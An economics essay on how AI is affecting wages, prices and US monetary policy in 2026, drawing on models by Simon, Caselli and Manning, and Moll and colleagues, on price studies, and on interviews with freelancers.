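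The result depends on how quickly output grows. In the example, an immediate rise of 11% would have kept real wages level despite the smaller labour share, without any need for higher prices. AI software can spread faster than the tractor did, but it also needs data centres, chips and electricity, which take time to supply.

Without help from the central bank or the government, the same model can produce a slump. Income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it, so firms sell less and stop investing. Lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before. But weak spending by workers may later require interest rates below zero, which a central bank cannot easily set because people can hold cash instead.

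Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. Both make workers cheaper to employ without reducing their take-home pay, so they reduce inflation while supporting spending. Their model leaves out foreign trade and any scientific discoveries that AI might make, and its workers own no shares or other capital. They say they are showing that policy could decide whether a slump happens, not predicting one.

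### Would there be enough buyers?

A more alarming version of this argument spread widely in February 2026, when the newsletter Citrini Research published a "thought experiment" written as a report from 2028. As Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in *Deutsche Bank asked AI if it's true*, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and struggling companies cut costs by buying more AI. Measured national output looks healthy, but households don't receive the income. In this scenario, which is fictional and not a model forecast, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the American stock market falls by 38%.

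Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give the idea a formal basis. They argue that firms would keep laying off their own customers even if they foresaw the consequences, because each firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI does the same job for $30, which saves the firm $70. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35 in sales (half of $70). With ten equal firms, the one that laid off the worker loses only $3.50 of this. These proportions come from the paper. To complete the example, let the cost of fitting AI into the firm rise steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost uses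 up what it gains:

| Industry | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 35% | +$6.13 | −24.5% |
| Ten firms | 66.5% | +$1.16 | −46.6% |
| Very many firms | 70% | $0 | −49% |

Competition makes firms automate up to twice as many jobs as would be best for their own profits. An agreement to hold back would not last, because every firm would earn more by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income, retraining, profit taxes and giving workers shares all fail to fully remove the problem. A tax on each automated job works if it equals the sales other firms lose when that job is automated, which would be $31.50 with ten firms. A basic income would not change how much firms automate, but it would replace some of the missing spending.

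The basic version of the model is little help in judging whether people end up with fewer goods. Firms produce and sell the same amount however much they automate, and when spending falls, the price falls until everything is sold. The calculation includes profits and wages in money but omits buyers' gain from the lower price, which might make up for lost pay. Many of the laid-off workers would still be worse off, but other people would buy the goods those workers could no longer afford.

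Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume at first that owners spend nothing on the industry's goods, then relax this assumption and report that the problem remains. But money that leaves one industry can be spent in another. All sales revenue becomes someone's income, so the whole economy can run short of buyers only if people save income that nobody borrows to invest.

So far, AI has increased spending. Warsh estimated in August 2026 that building AI infrastructure probably accounted for more than half of that year's growth in business investment, and American unemployment was 4.1%. This is good evidence that there was no shortage of demand that year, but weaker evidence about what happens after the construction boom ends, especially if AI has replaced many more workers by then. The central bank could cut interest rates if demand then fell short, but Fornaro and Wolf's model shows why that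 might not be enough.

### The Federal Reserve's argument in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, wrote in November 2025 that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" (Levin 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*). The argument is that if AI lets the economy produce more, spending can grow without pushing up prices, and the Fed can keep interest rates lower.

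At his first press conference, in June, Warsh spoke of "a race between supply and demand", as American Banker reported in *'We have a task force for that'*. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the leaders of the group he set up to study the question: the technology investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. All three have ties to companies that invest in AI or sell it, and Andreessen had already promoted the idea that AI would lower inflation.

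Warsh was also optimistic about pay when he presented the *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* in July. He told House members that there would be more work and higher wages if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies, FedScoop reported, but added that this change was probably bigger.

By late August, he was presenting the effects of AI mainly as open questions. He asked when productivity would rise, whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how much of the gain would go to chipmakers and AI companies rather than consumers. He was firmer about inflation, which stood at 3.7% on the Fed's preferred measure. He found that 54% of the 199 categories in the index had gone up by more than 3% in a year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. That looks like a general rise in prices, not just more expensive computers or petrol.

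At the same conference, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff questioned the idea that AI would allow low interest rates. According to ABC News' *Warsh raises stakes for Fed's next meeting* (2026), he said that if AI did speed up growth sharply, interest rates would probably rise. Firms would want to borrow more to invest, and households expecting higher incomes would save less.

The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, the first increase since 2023. In October, Warsh told a meeting in Bangkok that AI was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side" (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026). Data centres need workers, chips and power now, while any cheaper goods come later. This explanation for inflation is simpler than Fornaro and Wolf's and fits 2026 better, because their model also predicts a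 weak labour market. The war with Iran had also pushed up the price of oil, so AI was only part of the cause of inflation.

Later that month the Fed kept its rate at 3.75–4%. Levin argued Warsh's faith in AI could lead the Fed to stop raising rates too early if AI shares fell. Anna Paulson, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, said AI was clearly affecting prices, though its effect on productivity was still unclear.

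Warsh gave more attention to the risks on 16 November, when he described three possible futures. Inquisitr reports in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) that the best one combines fast growth with nearly full employment. In another, growth is fast but automation raises unemployment. In the last, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. He presented these as illustrations, not forecasts. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that he did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for rising prices and supported further rate increases.

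Warsh still expected AI to make the country richer in the long run, but over the year he changed his account of the timing and the risks. In August he said that the Fed's goals of stable prices and full employment do not conflict. Fornaro and Wolf's model implies that they would in his second scenario, at least at first. Higher interest rates would hold down prices, but more jobs would be lost, while lower rates would protect jobs by letting inflation reduce real wages.

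## Prices and pay in work that AI has entered since 2022

Kevin Warsh's hope for lower inflation depends on AI making goods and services cheaper. In April 2026, two researchers at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles America's national accounts, published an early test of whether it does. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) covers 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023. The researchers used a Census Bureau survey to rank broad sectors by how much their firms used AI, then compared the 11 industries in the top quarter of sectors with the other 50.

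### Slower price rises where firms use AI most

In 2022 and 2023, output prices rose by about 2.3% a year in the AI-intensive industries and 5.6% in the others. Before 2022, prices in the AI-intensive industries were already rising about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than in the others, so the gap widened by about 2.3 points, which is the estimated link with AI. Prices in the AI-intensive industries still rose faster than before 2022, but their growth sped up much less than in the other industries.

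The same data show which costs pushed prices up. In the table, productivity is the part of the price change that input costs don't explain, and a negative number means productivity held prices down. Small differences are due to rounding.

| Percentage points a year | AI-intensive, before 2022 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, before 2022 | Others, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
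| Capital, including profits | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Energy, materials and services | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Productivity | −0.8 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Output price | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

Compared with other industries, labour costs in AI-intensive industries added about 1.1 points less to prices than before, while payments to capital added about 1 point more. Most of the slower price growth therefore matches faster productivity growth. Owners may have kept what firms saved on labour, but the capital figure is too uncertain to prove this.

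Labour's share of revenue fell by about 0.9 percentage points a year in the AI-intensive industries and rose by 0.2 points elsewhere. Graduates accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Pay did not necessarily fall in the AI-intensive industries, since revenue may have grown faster than the wage bill.

Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused any of this. They compare industries that use a lot of AI with industries that use less, but many other things changed in those two years. They had no direct measure of each industry's spending on AI. The period is also poorly suited to studying generative AI, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. When they defined AI intensity from 2018 instead, the estimated gap was slightly larger, at 2.4 points.

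The two groups of industries are also very different. The AI-intensive ones spend about 4% of their revenue on materials and the others 24%, so most of the first group are probably office-based services. Factories, farms and restaurants had more trouble with shortages after the pandemic. In the main estimates, labour's smaller contribution to price growth was statistically clear only for workers without degrees, who account for about 6% of costs in the AI-intensive industries. That looks more like the result of rapid pay growth in restaurants and warehouses than of AI replacing office workers. But the relative fall in graduates' share of revenue was also statistically clear, as was their smaller contribution to prices under the 2018 definition. The figures therefore do not rule out an effect on office work.

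### Two studies with opposite answers

Swedroe (2026), in *AI and Inflation*, summarises a study by Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski, who compared industries in 24 EU countries using official figures on AI use in 2024. Where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, producer prices rose 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points less. The link was strongest in services, and there was no significant effect where few firms used AI.

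The share of firms using AI ranged from under 5% in some eastern European service industries to over 40% in some advanced manufacturing in the north and west. Across that range, the estimate implies a difference in inflation of about 1 to 2 points, similar to the American result. But in *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane, who sits on the board that runs the European Central Bank, described AI's effects on productivity, employment and inflation across the euro area as limited and uncertain so far.

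*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) finds instead that AI has raised inflation in the United States. It measures AI with a quarterly index that combines patents, investment, capital and data-centre activity. By this measure, AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation between 2007 and 2025, and more in recent years. A narrower measure of AI capital gave an estimate of nearly 1 point, while patents alone had no clear effect. After late 2022, producer prices rose 0.75 to 1 point a year faster in industries more exposed to AI.

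The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The BEA and European researchers used firms' own reports of using AI. Abo-Zaid's comparison of industries used the kinds of tasks workers do, so an industry counts as exposed if AI could do much of its work, even if few firms have adopted it. The quarterly index largely measures the construction of AI systems, and that construction can raise prices across the economy while the firms that use AI raise theirs more slowly.

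The choice of years could explain even more of the gap between the two American comparisons of industries. Industries that make goods raised prices sharply in 2022 and much less afterwards, while many office-based services kept raising theirs. Office-based services would therefore show relatively slow inflation in a study of 2022 and 2023, and relatively fast inflation in one that starts in late 2022, even if AI had no effect on prices. Applying both measures of AI to the same years would show how much this matters.

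Abo-Zaid's national estimate is also hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic, because AI investment and inflation both rose in the 2020s. The paper extends this pattern to project that AI will raise inflation by 1 point or more over the next ten years. That projection would be wrong if data-centre construction slowed and the promised savings arrived.

### What the building boom has made more expensive

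There is stronger evidence that AI has raised the prices of particular goods. Data centres compete with other buyers for chips, memory and electrical equipment, and suppliers need years to build new factories. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, reports that producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26% in the year to April 2026, the largest increase since records began in 1984. Producer prices for computers rose 7.8% in the year to February, also a record. By May, application software was up 8.5% and engineering work on power grids was up 7.3%.

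Smartphone prices rose by 1.4% in October 2026, the largest monthly rise on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Computer prices rose by nearly 6% over the three months to October, an annual rate of 25%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). Analysts blamed demand for AI chips, although Apple also launched a new phone that month. The bureau could not publish a yearly change for most items because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025.

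| Item | Price change in October 2026 | Share of household spending |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | +0.9% | 2.51% |
| Phones and similar equipment | +0.5% | 0.40% |
| Computers and accessories | +0.5% | 0.32% |
| Software and storage media | −1.5% | 0.03% |

If all four items became 10% more expensive, a household's usual basket would cost about 0.3% more, and electricity would account for three-quarters of the increase. By comparison, overall inflation was 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure (Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026)). The 0.3% estimate leaves out what households pay indirectly when shops and manufacturers pass on their own higher bills for computers and power.

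Electricity matters most to households, but the evidence on it is the most divided. Martucci (2026) reported in July, in *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher*, that power prices were rising faster than inflation. But the gap was small between March and October, when the monthly figures in BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) add up to a rise of 2.7% for electricity and 2.2% for all goods and services.

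A data centre can lower or raise its neighbours' electricity bills. Much of a power company's cost is fixed, since it has to maintain the same poles and wires however much power it sells. If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer pays part of these costs and everyone else's share falls. If the company has to build new plants and lines, the cost can raise everyone's bills.

EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found that doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential power prices by 3.5%. To isolate the effect of data centres, the study used the route map of a 1947 highway plan, which influenced where companies built them but has little other bearing on power prices today. A working paper from MIT estimated that data centres had raised residential rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates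 2.1%* (2026).

EPRI's data stop in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity and gas was cheap. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?* notes that power companies now wait a long time for turbines and transformers. The effect would also reverse if AI companies stopped needing the power, because the remaining customers would pay for the new equipment. Higher bills have causes other than data centres. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* finds that prices largely tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and outpaced it in 2025 for a range of regional reasons.

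### When better software counts as more expensive software

Software shows how hard it can be to tell whether a price has risen. The official price index for consumer software and accessories fell by about 5% a year for 25 years, then rose about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73%. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) argue in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* that a quarter to well over half of software's contribution to inflation may be measurement error.

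Statisticians normally follow the price of the same product from month to month. When a better version comes out, shops discount the old one, and the index records a fall. This method works badly for software subscriptions because the publisher keeps replacing the old version with an improved one. A higher fee then looks like a pure price rise, even if the customer now gets an AI assistant. Customers may also be using the AI features more, which costs the publisher more to provide.

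BEA also made the simpler mistake of pricing its software category, which contains no flash drives, with a consumer price index that includes them. Flash drive prices had risen 69% in four months because data centres were buying up the same kind of memory chip.

Barbarino and colleagues tried to correct both problems. They estimated that flash drives and blank discs made up 30% of the index, and subtracted the part of the index's increase that came from them. To adjust for quality, they averaged 117 comparisons of test scores between successive AI models and found an average improvement of 39% over the four months. They assumed that either a quarter or half of this improvement had reached ordinary software.

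Their correction for flash drives goes too far. Subtracting this part of the increase treats 30% of the category as if its price had stayed the same, when those items should have dropped out of the calculation completely. By their own estimate, software and apps alone rose at an annual rate of 74%, about as fast as the storage media. The last column shows the results with the storage media left out altogether:

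| Correction | Annual rate in their note | Annual rate for software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Storage media only | 52% | 74% |
| Also a quarter of the AI improvement | 22% | 31% |
| Also half of the AI improvement | 1% | 2% |

Whether software became more expensive therefore depends almost entirely on the adjustment for quality, and nobody knows how large that adjustment should be. A higher score on a mathematics test is little help in estimating what a better spreadsheet is worth to a family doing its budget. Someone who wants only the old features but can no longer buy them separately really is paying more.

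Other indexes add to the doubt. The official price of software bought by businesses fell at an annual rate of 11.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (FRED, *Gross Private Domestic Investment*, 2026), while the consumer price index for software and accessories rose by a record 17% in the year to June (Hoenig, *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, 2026). Families and firms buy different programs, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

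In its September update, BEA began combining the old index with producer prices for games and for online hosting, as it had announced in August (BEA 2026). This makes the mix of products more realistic, but BEA mentioned no adjustment for better AI features in the announcement.

### The falling cost of using AI

By contrast, the cost of using AI of a given quality has collapsed. AI companies often charge by the token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. The fund manager GSFM's *Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026) puts the cost of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 at $60 when OpenAI announced GPT-4 and 5 cents in January 2026, a fall of more than 99.9%.

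This fall in price changes little for short pieces of writing. A 1,000-word article takes roughly 1,300 tokens, which cost about 8 cents even at the original price, far less than any human writer would charge. The fall matters more for long jobs. A program that runs for hours and uses 50 million tokens would have cost $3,000 at the old price but only $2.50 at the new one.

These savings apply only to buyers who are satisfied with the quality AI models offered in 2023. Newer, better models cost more per token, and people give them longer tasks, so a firm's AI bill can rise even as the price of a given level of quality falls. How much of the savings reaches buyers also depends on how hard AI companies compete.

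### Fewer jobs or lower rates?

A freelancer's income is the number of jobs multiplied by the average pay per job, and AI can reduce either. Most studies of freelancing since 2022 provide more evidence on the number of jobs than on pay. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises the main results. On one large platform, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell by 21%, relative to posts for jobs with more manual work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Another study found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both jobs and earnings.

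None of this proves that clients paid less for the same work. Earnings fall when there are fewer jobs, even if the rate for each job stays the same. Average pay per job can also rise while rates stay the same or fall, if clients use AI for simple logos and hire people only for difficult designs. To measure a cut in rates, researchers would have to follow the price of the same task over time, as Hasan recommends.

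### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Hasan, who had worked as a freelancer for three years, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 and published the results in November 2026. Most were students who sold design, programming, marketing or writing to clients in richer countries. Of the 30, 21 used AI in their work. Sixteen, including 13 of the AI users, said that AI was replacing freelance work. Eleven of those 16 thought it mainly threatened other people, such as beginners or those in other trades.

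Some freelancers described lower rates. One said that designers in his community used to have an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than $5, but that people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template websites such as Canva. Another said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too". Clients can use this argument to bargain even if they never use AI to do the job.

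Other clients use AI for the first part of a project and pay a person to finish it. One web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a program with AI before getting stuck. The remaining work usually needs an experienced developer, so beginners have fewer simple jobs to learn from.

These accounts show how AI could lower rates, but not how often it does. Only three of the 30 freelancers directly described pressure on prices, and none said that using AI had lowered their own rates. Hasan found the participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and heard only the freelancers' side of the negotiations.

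Hourly pay can rise even when the rate per job falls. Suppose a designer makes ten logos a week at $5 each and spends four hours on each. The designer earns $50 for 40 hours, or $1.25 an hour. AI then cuts the time per logo to one hour, and the price falls to $2. Hourly pay rises to $2, but the designer now needs 25 orders to earn the same $50. With only 15 orders, weekly income falls to $30, although the designer has 25 more free hours to look for other work.

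Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind", which closely resembles Cochrane's treadmill for farmers. A freelancer who refuses to use AI works more slowly than competitors who use it, and the price falls anyway. New freelancers can also join easily and underbid the others, much as newcomers crowded into handloom weaving.

Clients gain when logos get cheaper. A Bangladeshi student who designs logos buys few of them, so the lower price does almost nothing to make up for the lost income. The weaver had a less extreme version of this problem, because the weaver's family bought some cloth and so gained something from its lower price.

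### Pay for employees

Salaried workers are better protected than freelancers from falling rates, at least for a while. In one experiment that Hasan cites, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. A freelancer who charges by the article gains from working faster until rates fall. An employee on a fixed salary usually earns the same, and the employer gets the extra time.

In a May 2026 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa found that hiring in general had slowed in the United States since 2022, but saw little evidence that AI had reduced job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to it (summarised in Technology Policy Institute, *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026). Programmers may be an exception, since Crane and Soto found that growth in coding jobs has slowed. Both studies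 are about the number of jobs, and employers can advertise as many jobs as before while offering lower pay.

The BEA data allow a rough estimate of pay. Dividing labour's contribution to price growth by its share of revenue gives the approximate growth in pay:

| Pay growth per year | Before 2022 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Other industries | 2.8% | 6.2% |

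American consumer prices rose by about 6% a year over those two years. Workers in the AI-intensive industries therefore lost about 3% of their buying power each year, while workers elsewhere roughly kept up with prices. Pay in the AI-intensive industries grew almost as fast as before, and most of the gap opened because pay growth sped up everywhere else. AI may have helped employers hold pay down, but a shortage of restaurant and warehouse workers after the pandemic could produce the same figures even if AI had no effect.

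## The proof that better machines raise the average wage, and the conditions it needs

Pay can fall behind in the industries that use a new technology and still rise across the economy, because workers and spending move elsewhere. In economists' models of the whole economy, better machines must raise the average real wage under certain conditions. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, published a simple version of the proof in 1965.

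### Simon's equation

According to a retelling on the economics blog Digitopoly, Simon began by wondering what had happened to the horses. Unlike horses, workers do not become fewer when demand for their work falls, so his model keeps their number fixed. They make a single good, which people can consume or use as capital, as a farmer can eat grain or sow it.

Making one unit of the good takes an amount a of labour and an amount b of capital. The wage is w, the interest rate is r and the price of the good is 1. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost:

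wa + (1 + r)b = 1

The capital costs (1 + r)b because the firm uses it up and has to repay it with interest. With only one good, the real wage and the product wage are the same.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10%. The wage is then 0.90. A new method needs less labour (a = 0.4) but more capital (b = 0.55). At the old wage, a unit would cost only 0.965 to make, so firms that switch earn a profit and try to expand. They compete for the same workers and push up the wage until the profit is gone. The table shows the result for 100 workers:

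| | Old method, r = 10% | New method, r = 10% | New method, r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Output, less the capital used up | 100 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Total wages | 90 | 98.75 | 71.25 |
| Total interest | 10 | 13.75 | 41.25 |

If the interest rate stays at 10%, the wage rises by almost 10%, although each unit takes a fifth less labour. Everyone still has a job because firms now produce 250 units before replacing their capital, up from 200. But this expansion takes 37.5% more capital. If savers will supply the extra capital only at a higher interest rate, workers gain less, and they lose once the rate passes about 16%. At 30%, the country is still 12.5% richer, but lenders receive more than the whole gain.

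Going back to the old method would not help, because with interest at 30% it would pay a wage of 0.70, slightly less than the new method does. Workers in the last column are worse off because capital has become expensive.

Simon concluded that with a constant interest rate, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages". He allowed for an exception when a new method needs so much capital that interest rates rise sharply.

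### Three results and a short proof

Half a century later, two economists at the London School of Economics found the same result without knowing of Simon's. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, extended it to an economy with many goods and many types of worker. They compare steady states, in which wages and the amount of capital have stopped changing, and ask whether real wages are higher where technology is better. They reach three results:

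- The average real wage rises if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
- At least one type of worker gains, even if investment goods do become relatively more expensive.
- Every type of worker gains if people can move so freely between occupations that the gaps in pay between them stay fixed.

All three results depend on constant returns to scale, perfect competition and an unchanged interest rate. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) state the second result more cautiously, writing that new technology is "unlikely" to lower every worker's wage.

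The proof is short when there is one good and one type of worker. Let F be yearly output, L the number of workers, K the amount of capital and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

1. With constant returns and perfect competition, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, and these payments add up to exactly the whole of output. Workers therefore receive whatever is left after the payment for capital: wL = F − (r + δ)K.
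2. A small improvement in technology raises output by an amount G, even with the same workers and capital.
3. Firms may also add capital. They stop when another unit would add only as much to output as it costs, which is r + δ. The extra capital therefore just pays for itself and leaves total wages unchanged.
4. Total wages rise by the whole of G.

Workers get all of the gain because labour is the only input whose supply is fixed. Savers supply more capital at the same interest rate, so the owners of capital can't charge more when it becomes more useful. Labour's share of income can still fall. In the example with Simon's equation, at an interest rate of 10%, labour's share falls from 90% to about 88% even though the wage rises, because the amount of capital grows faster than total wages.

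### Why the price of machines matters

A machine's yearly rent has to cover interest on its price and the cost of wear. If machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods, the rent on existing machines falls, which leaves more of the output for workers. If machines get relatively more expensive, their owners collect more rent, and the increase can exceed the gain in output.

In an online appendix, Caselli and Manning give an example in which the average wage falls. This version uses invented numbers. Ninety workers use 90 machines to make consumer goods, while ten others build machines by hand and cannot change jobs. The interest rate is 5%, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. A new method raises the output of consumer goods by 10% but makes production depend less on each worker and more on each machine. The method of building machines does not improve.

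| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods produced | 90 | 99 |
| Price of a machine | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Wage in consumer goods | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Wage of machine builders | 1.35 | 2.48 |
| Average wage | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Owners' income after replacing worn-out machines | 13.5 | 24.75 |

The ten machine builders do very well, as the second result requires, but the average wage falls by about 3%. If workers in consumer goods could learn to build machines, many would switch, the supply of machines would grow, and their price would fall. Caselli and Manning's example somewhat resembles the shortage of chips for data centres, though they did not intend it to be realistic.

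For decades, investment goods became relatively cheaper. DiCecio's *Relative Price of Investment Goods* (2025) puts their relative price at the end of 2024, the last date in the series, about 12% below its 2017 level and 2.6% below its level a year earlier. Comparing the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Equipment* (2026) with its index of consumer prices, *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), gives the relative price of equipment alone. The table adds figures for computers from the bureau's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). The last row uses investment prices from FRED and consumer prices from EconoTimes' *U.S. GDP Grows at a 3.4% Annualized Rate in Third Quarter* (2026).

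| Investment goods and period | Their price | Consumer prices | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, 2017–21 | +0.1% | +9.0% | −8.1% |
| Equipment, 2021–25 | +15.5% | +16.5% | −0.8% |
| Computers, year to early 2026 | +5.0% | +3.1% | +1.8% |
| All private investment, year to third quarter 2026 | +2.7% | +3.6% | −0.9% |

The relative price of investment goods was therefore still falling slightly in 2026. But much of that year's fall came from a jump in consumer prices in the second quarter, when they rose at an annual rate of 5.3%, or 3.6% without food and energy (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). In the third quarter, investment goods prices rose at an annual rate of 3.0% and consumer prices at only 2.1%, according to the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

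Computers used to have some of the steepest price falls. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, their price fell 86% during the 1990s but only 11% between 2010 and 2020. It then rose about 8% over the next five years, even after the usual adjustment for quality.

The price data support the theorem less clearly than they did in 2017, particularly for the equipment that AI uses most. That doesn't mean AI is about to lower the average wage. Falling machine prices guarantee a gain if the other assumptions hold, but wages can also rise when machine prices don't fall. The condition that machine prices fall also concerns the long run, and chips may get cheaper again when manufacturers have built enough factories.

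### A scarce input or a wider markup

A common defense of constant returns to scale, that a firm can always build a second factory just like the first, fails if the factory needs something that nobody can produce more of. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth used to make robots.

Suppose yearly output is 100, of which workers receive 60, owners of capital 30 and owners of a scarce mineral 10. New technology raises output to 106, but every firm now wants the mineral, so its owners can raise their price and take 18. If capital still gets 30, only 58 remains for workers. A higher return on capital encourages people to save more, which adds to the supply of capital, but a higher price for the mineral cannot create more of it. The same could happen with land or energy if machines did all human work.

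Markups can also absorb the gain if the new technology weakens competition and lets sellers raise them. Constant markups do not affect the results, because every price is the same multiple of cost before and after the improvement. In Simon's equation, the new method costs 0.965 at the old wage, so if sellers who used to charge no markup add 3.6% to their costs, nothing is left for a pay rise. With a 10% markup, the wage falls to about 0.76. Caselli and Manning accept this possibility, but regard it as a problem of competition more than a direct effect of the machines.

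The results can hold even when firms have some market power, for example when a firm must charge a markup to cover large fixed costs. They still hold if new firms can enter freely until no firm makes extra profit, and if fixed costs use labour and other inputs in the same proportions as everyday production. They may not hold if new technology changes fixed costs and everyday production costs differently, or if it mainly helps firms that are already ahead.

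### When savers want a higher return

Caselli and Manning were more doubtful about a rising interest rate. In most standard models, the rate in a steady state without growth depends on how impatient people are, and the two economists saw no particular reason for technology to change that. They treated a higher rate as only a hypothetical possibility. The economist Benjamin Moll commented under Digitopoly's post that he and two colleagues were working on a model that would "break this result".

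That model appears in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), which changes the assumption about how much capital people will supply. In the textbook model, a family saves for ever. If the return on capital rises above the level that just makes up for the family's impatience, the family keeps saving until the return falls back. The supply of capital is then perfectly elastic, meaning savers eventually provide any amount at the same return.

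Real fortunes often disappear. Heirs spend them, businesses fail, and new households start with nothing but their pay. Moll and colleagues represent all this by giving each household a fixed chance, p, of losing all its wealth in any year. People have to keep rebuilding the country's capital out of their wages, so if firms want more capital relative to wages, they have to offer savers a higher return. In the simplest version of the model, without long-run growth, the return is:

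r = ρ + pσα

Here ρ measures impatience, σ measures how reluctant people are to put off spending, and α is capital's share of income after allowing for wear. Automation raises capital's share and therefore the return, unless p is zero, in which case the return is fixed, as in the textbook model. Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5% a year and σ at 2, so a 10-point rise in capital's share raises the return by 0.9 percentage points.

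A small rise in the return can cancel the gain in wages because it applies to all capital, old as well as new. When the interest rate changes, the short proof becomes:

change in total wages = G − K × change in r

Suppose yearly output is 100, wages are 65.5 and capital is worth 300, which roughly matches the United States in 1980. Automation makes the economy 2.5% more productive, so G is 2.5. If the return on capital stays the same, wages rise by 3.8%. If the return rises by about 0.8 percentage points, the whole gain goes to capital owners, and if it rises by one point, wages fall by about 0.8%. If firms also add a lot of capital, an even smaller rise in the return is enough to cancel the wage gain, because there is more capital to pay for.

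To see how large the effect could be, Moll and colleagues assumed that automation caused all of the fall in labour's share of American corporate output between 1980 and 2014, from 65.5% to about 57%. They also assumed that machines did automated tasks for 30% less than workers would have. Together, these assumptions produce the 2.5% gain in productivity.

In the basic model, the return on capital rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. Output per worker grows by 11%, but labour's share of output falls by proportionally more, from 65.5% to 57%, so the average wage is 3% lower in 2020 (0.57 × 1.11 ÷ 0.655 is about 0.97). In the long run it is 1% lower. When the supply of capital is perfectly elastic, the same automation leads to much more investment and raises the average wage.

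A fuller version of the model adds risky investments and 100 groups of workers, who differ in how much of their work was routine. The average wage hardly changes in this version, but individual groups gain or lose a lot:

| Group | Long-run change |
|---|---|
| Wages at the 25th percentile | −10% |
| Wages at the 95th percentile | +7% |
| Total income, bottom half | −5% to −10% |
| Total income, 50th to 80th percentile | little change |
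| Total income, top 0.1% | +55% |

The top 0.1% gain mainly because a higher return lets successful investors build fortunes faster. If capital were perfectly elastic, incomes at every level would rise by 10% to 18%.

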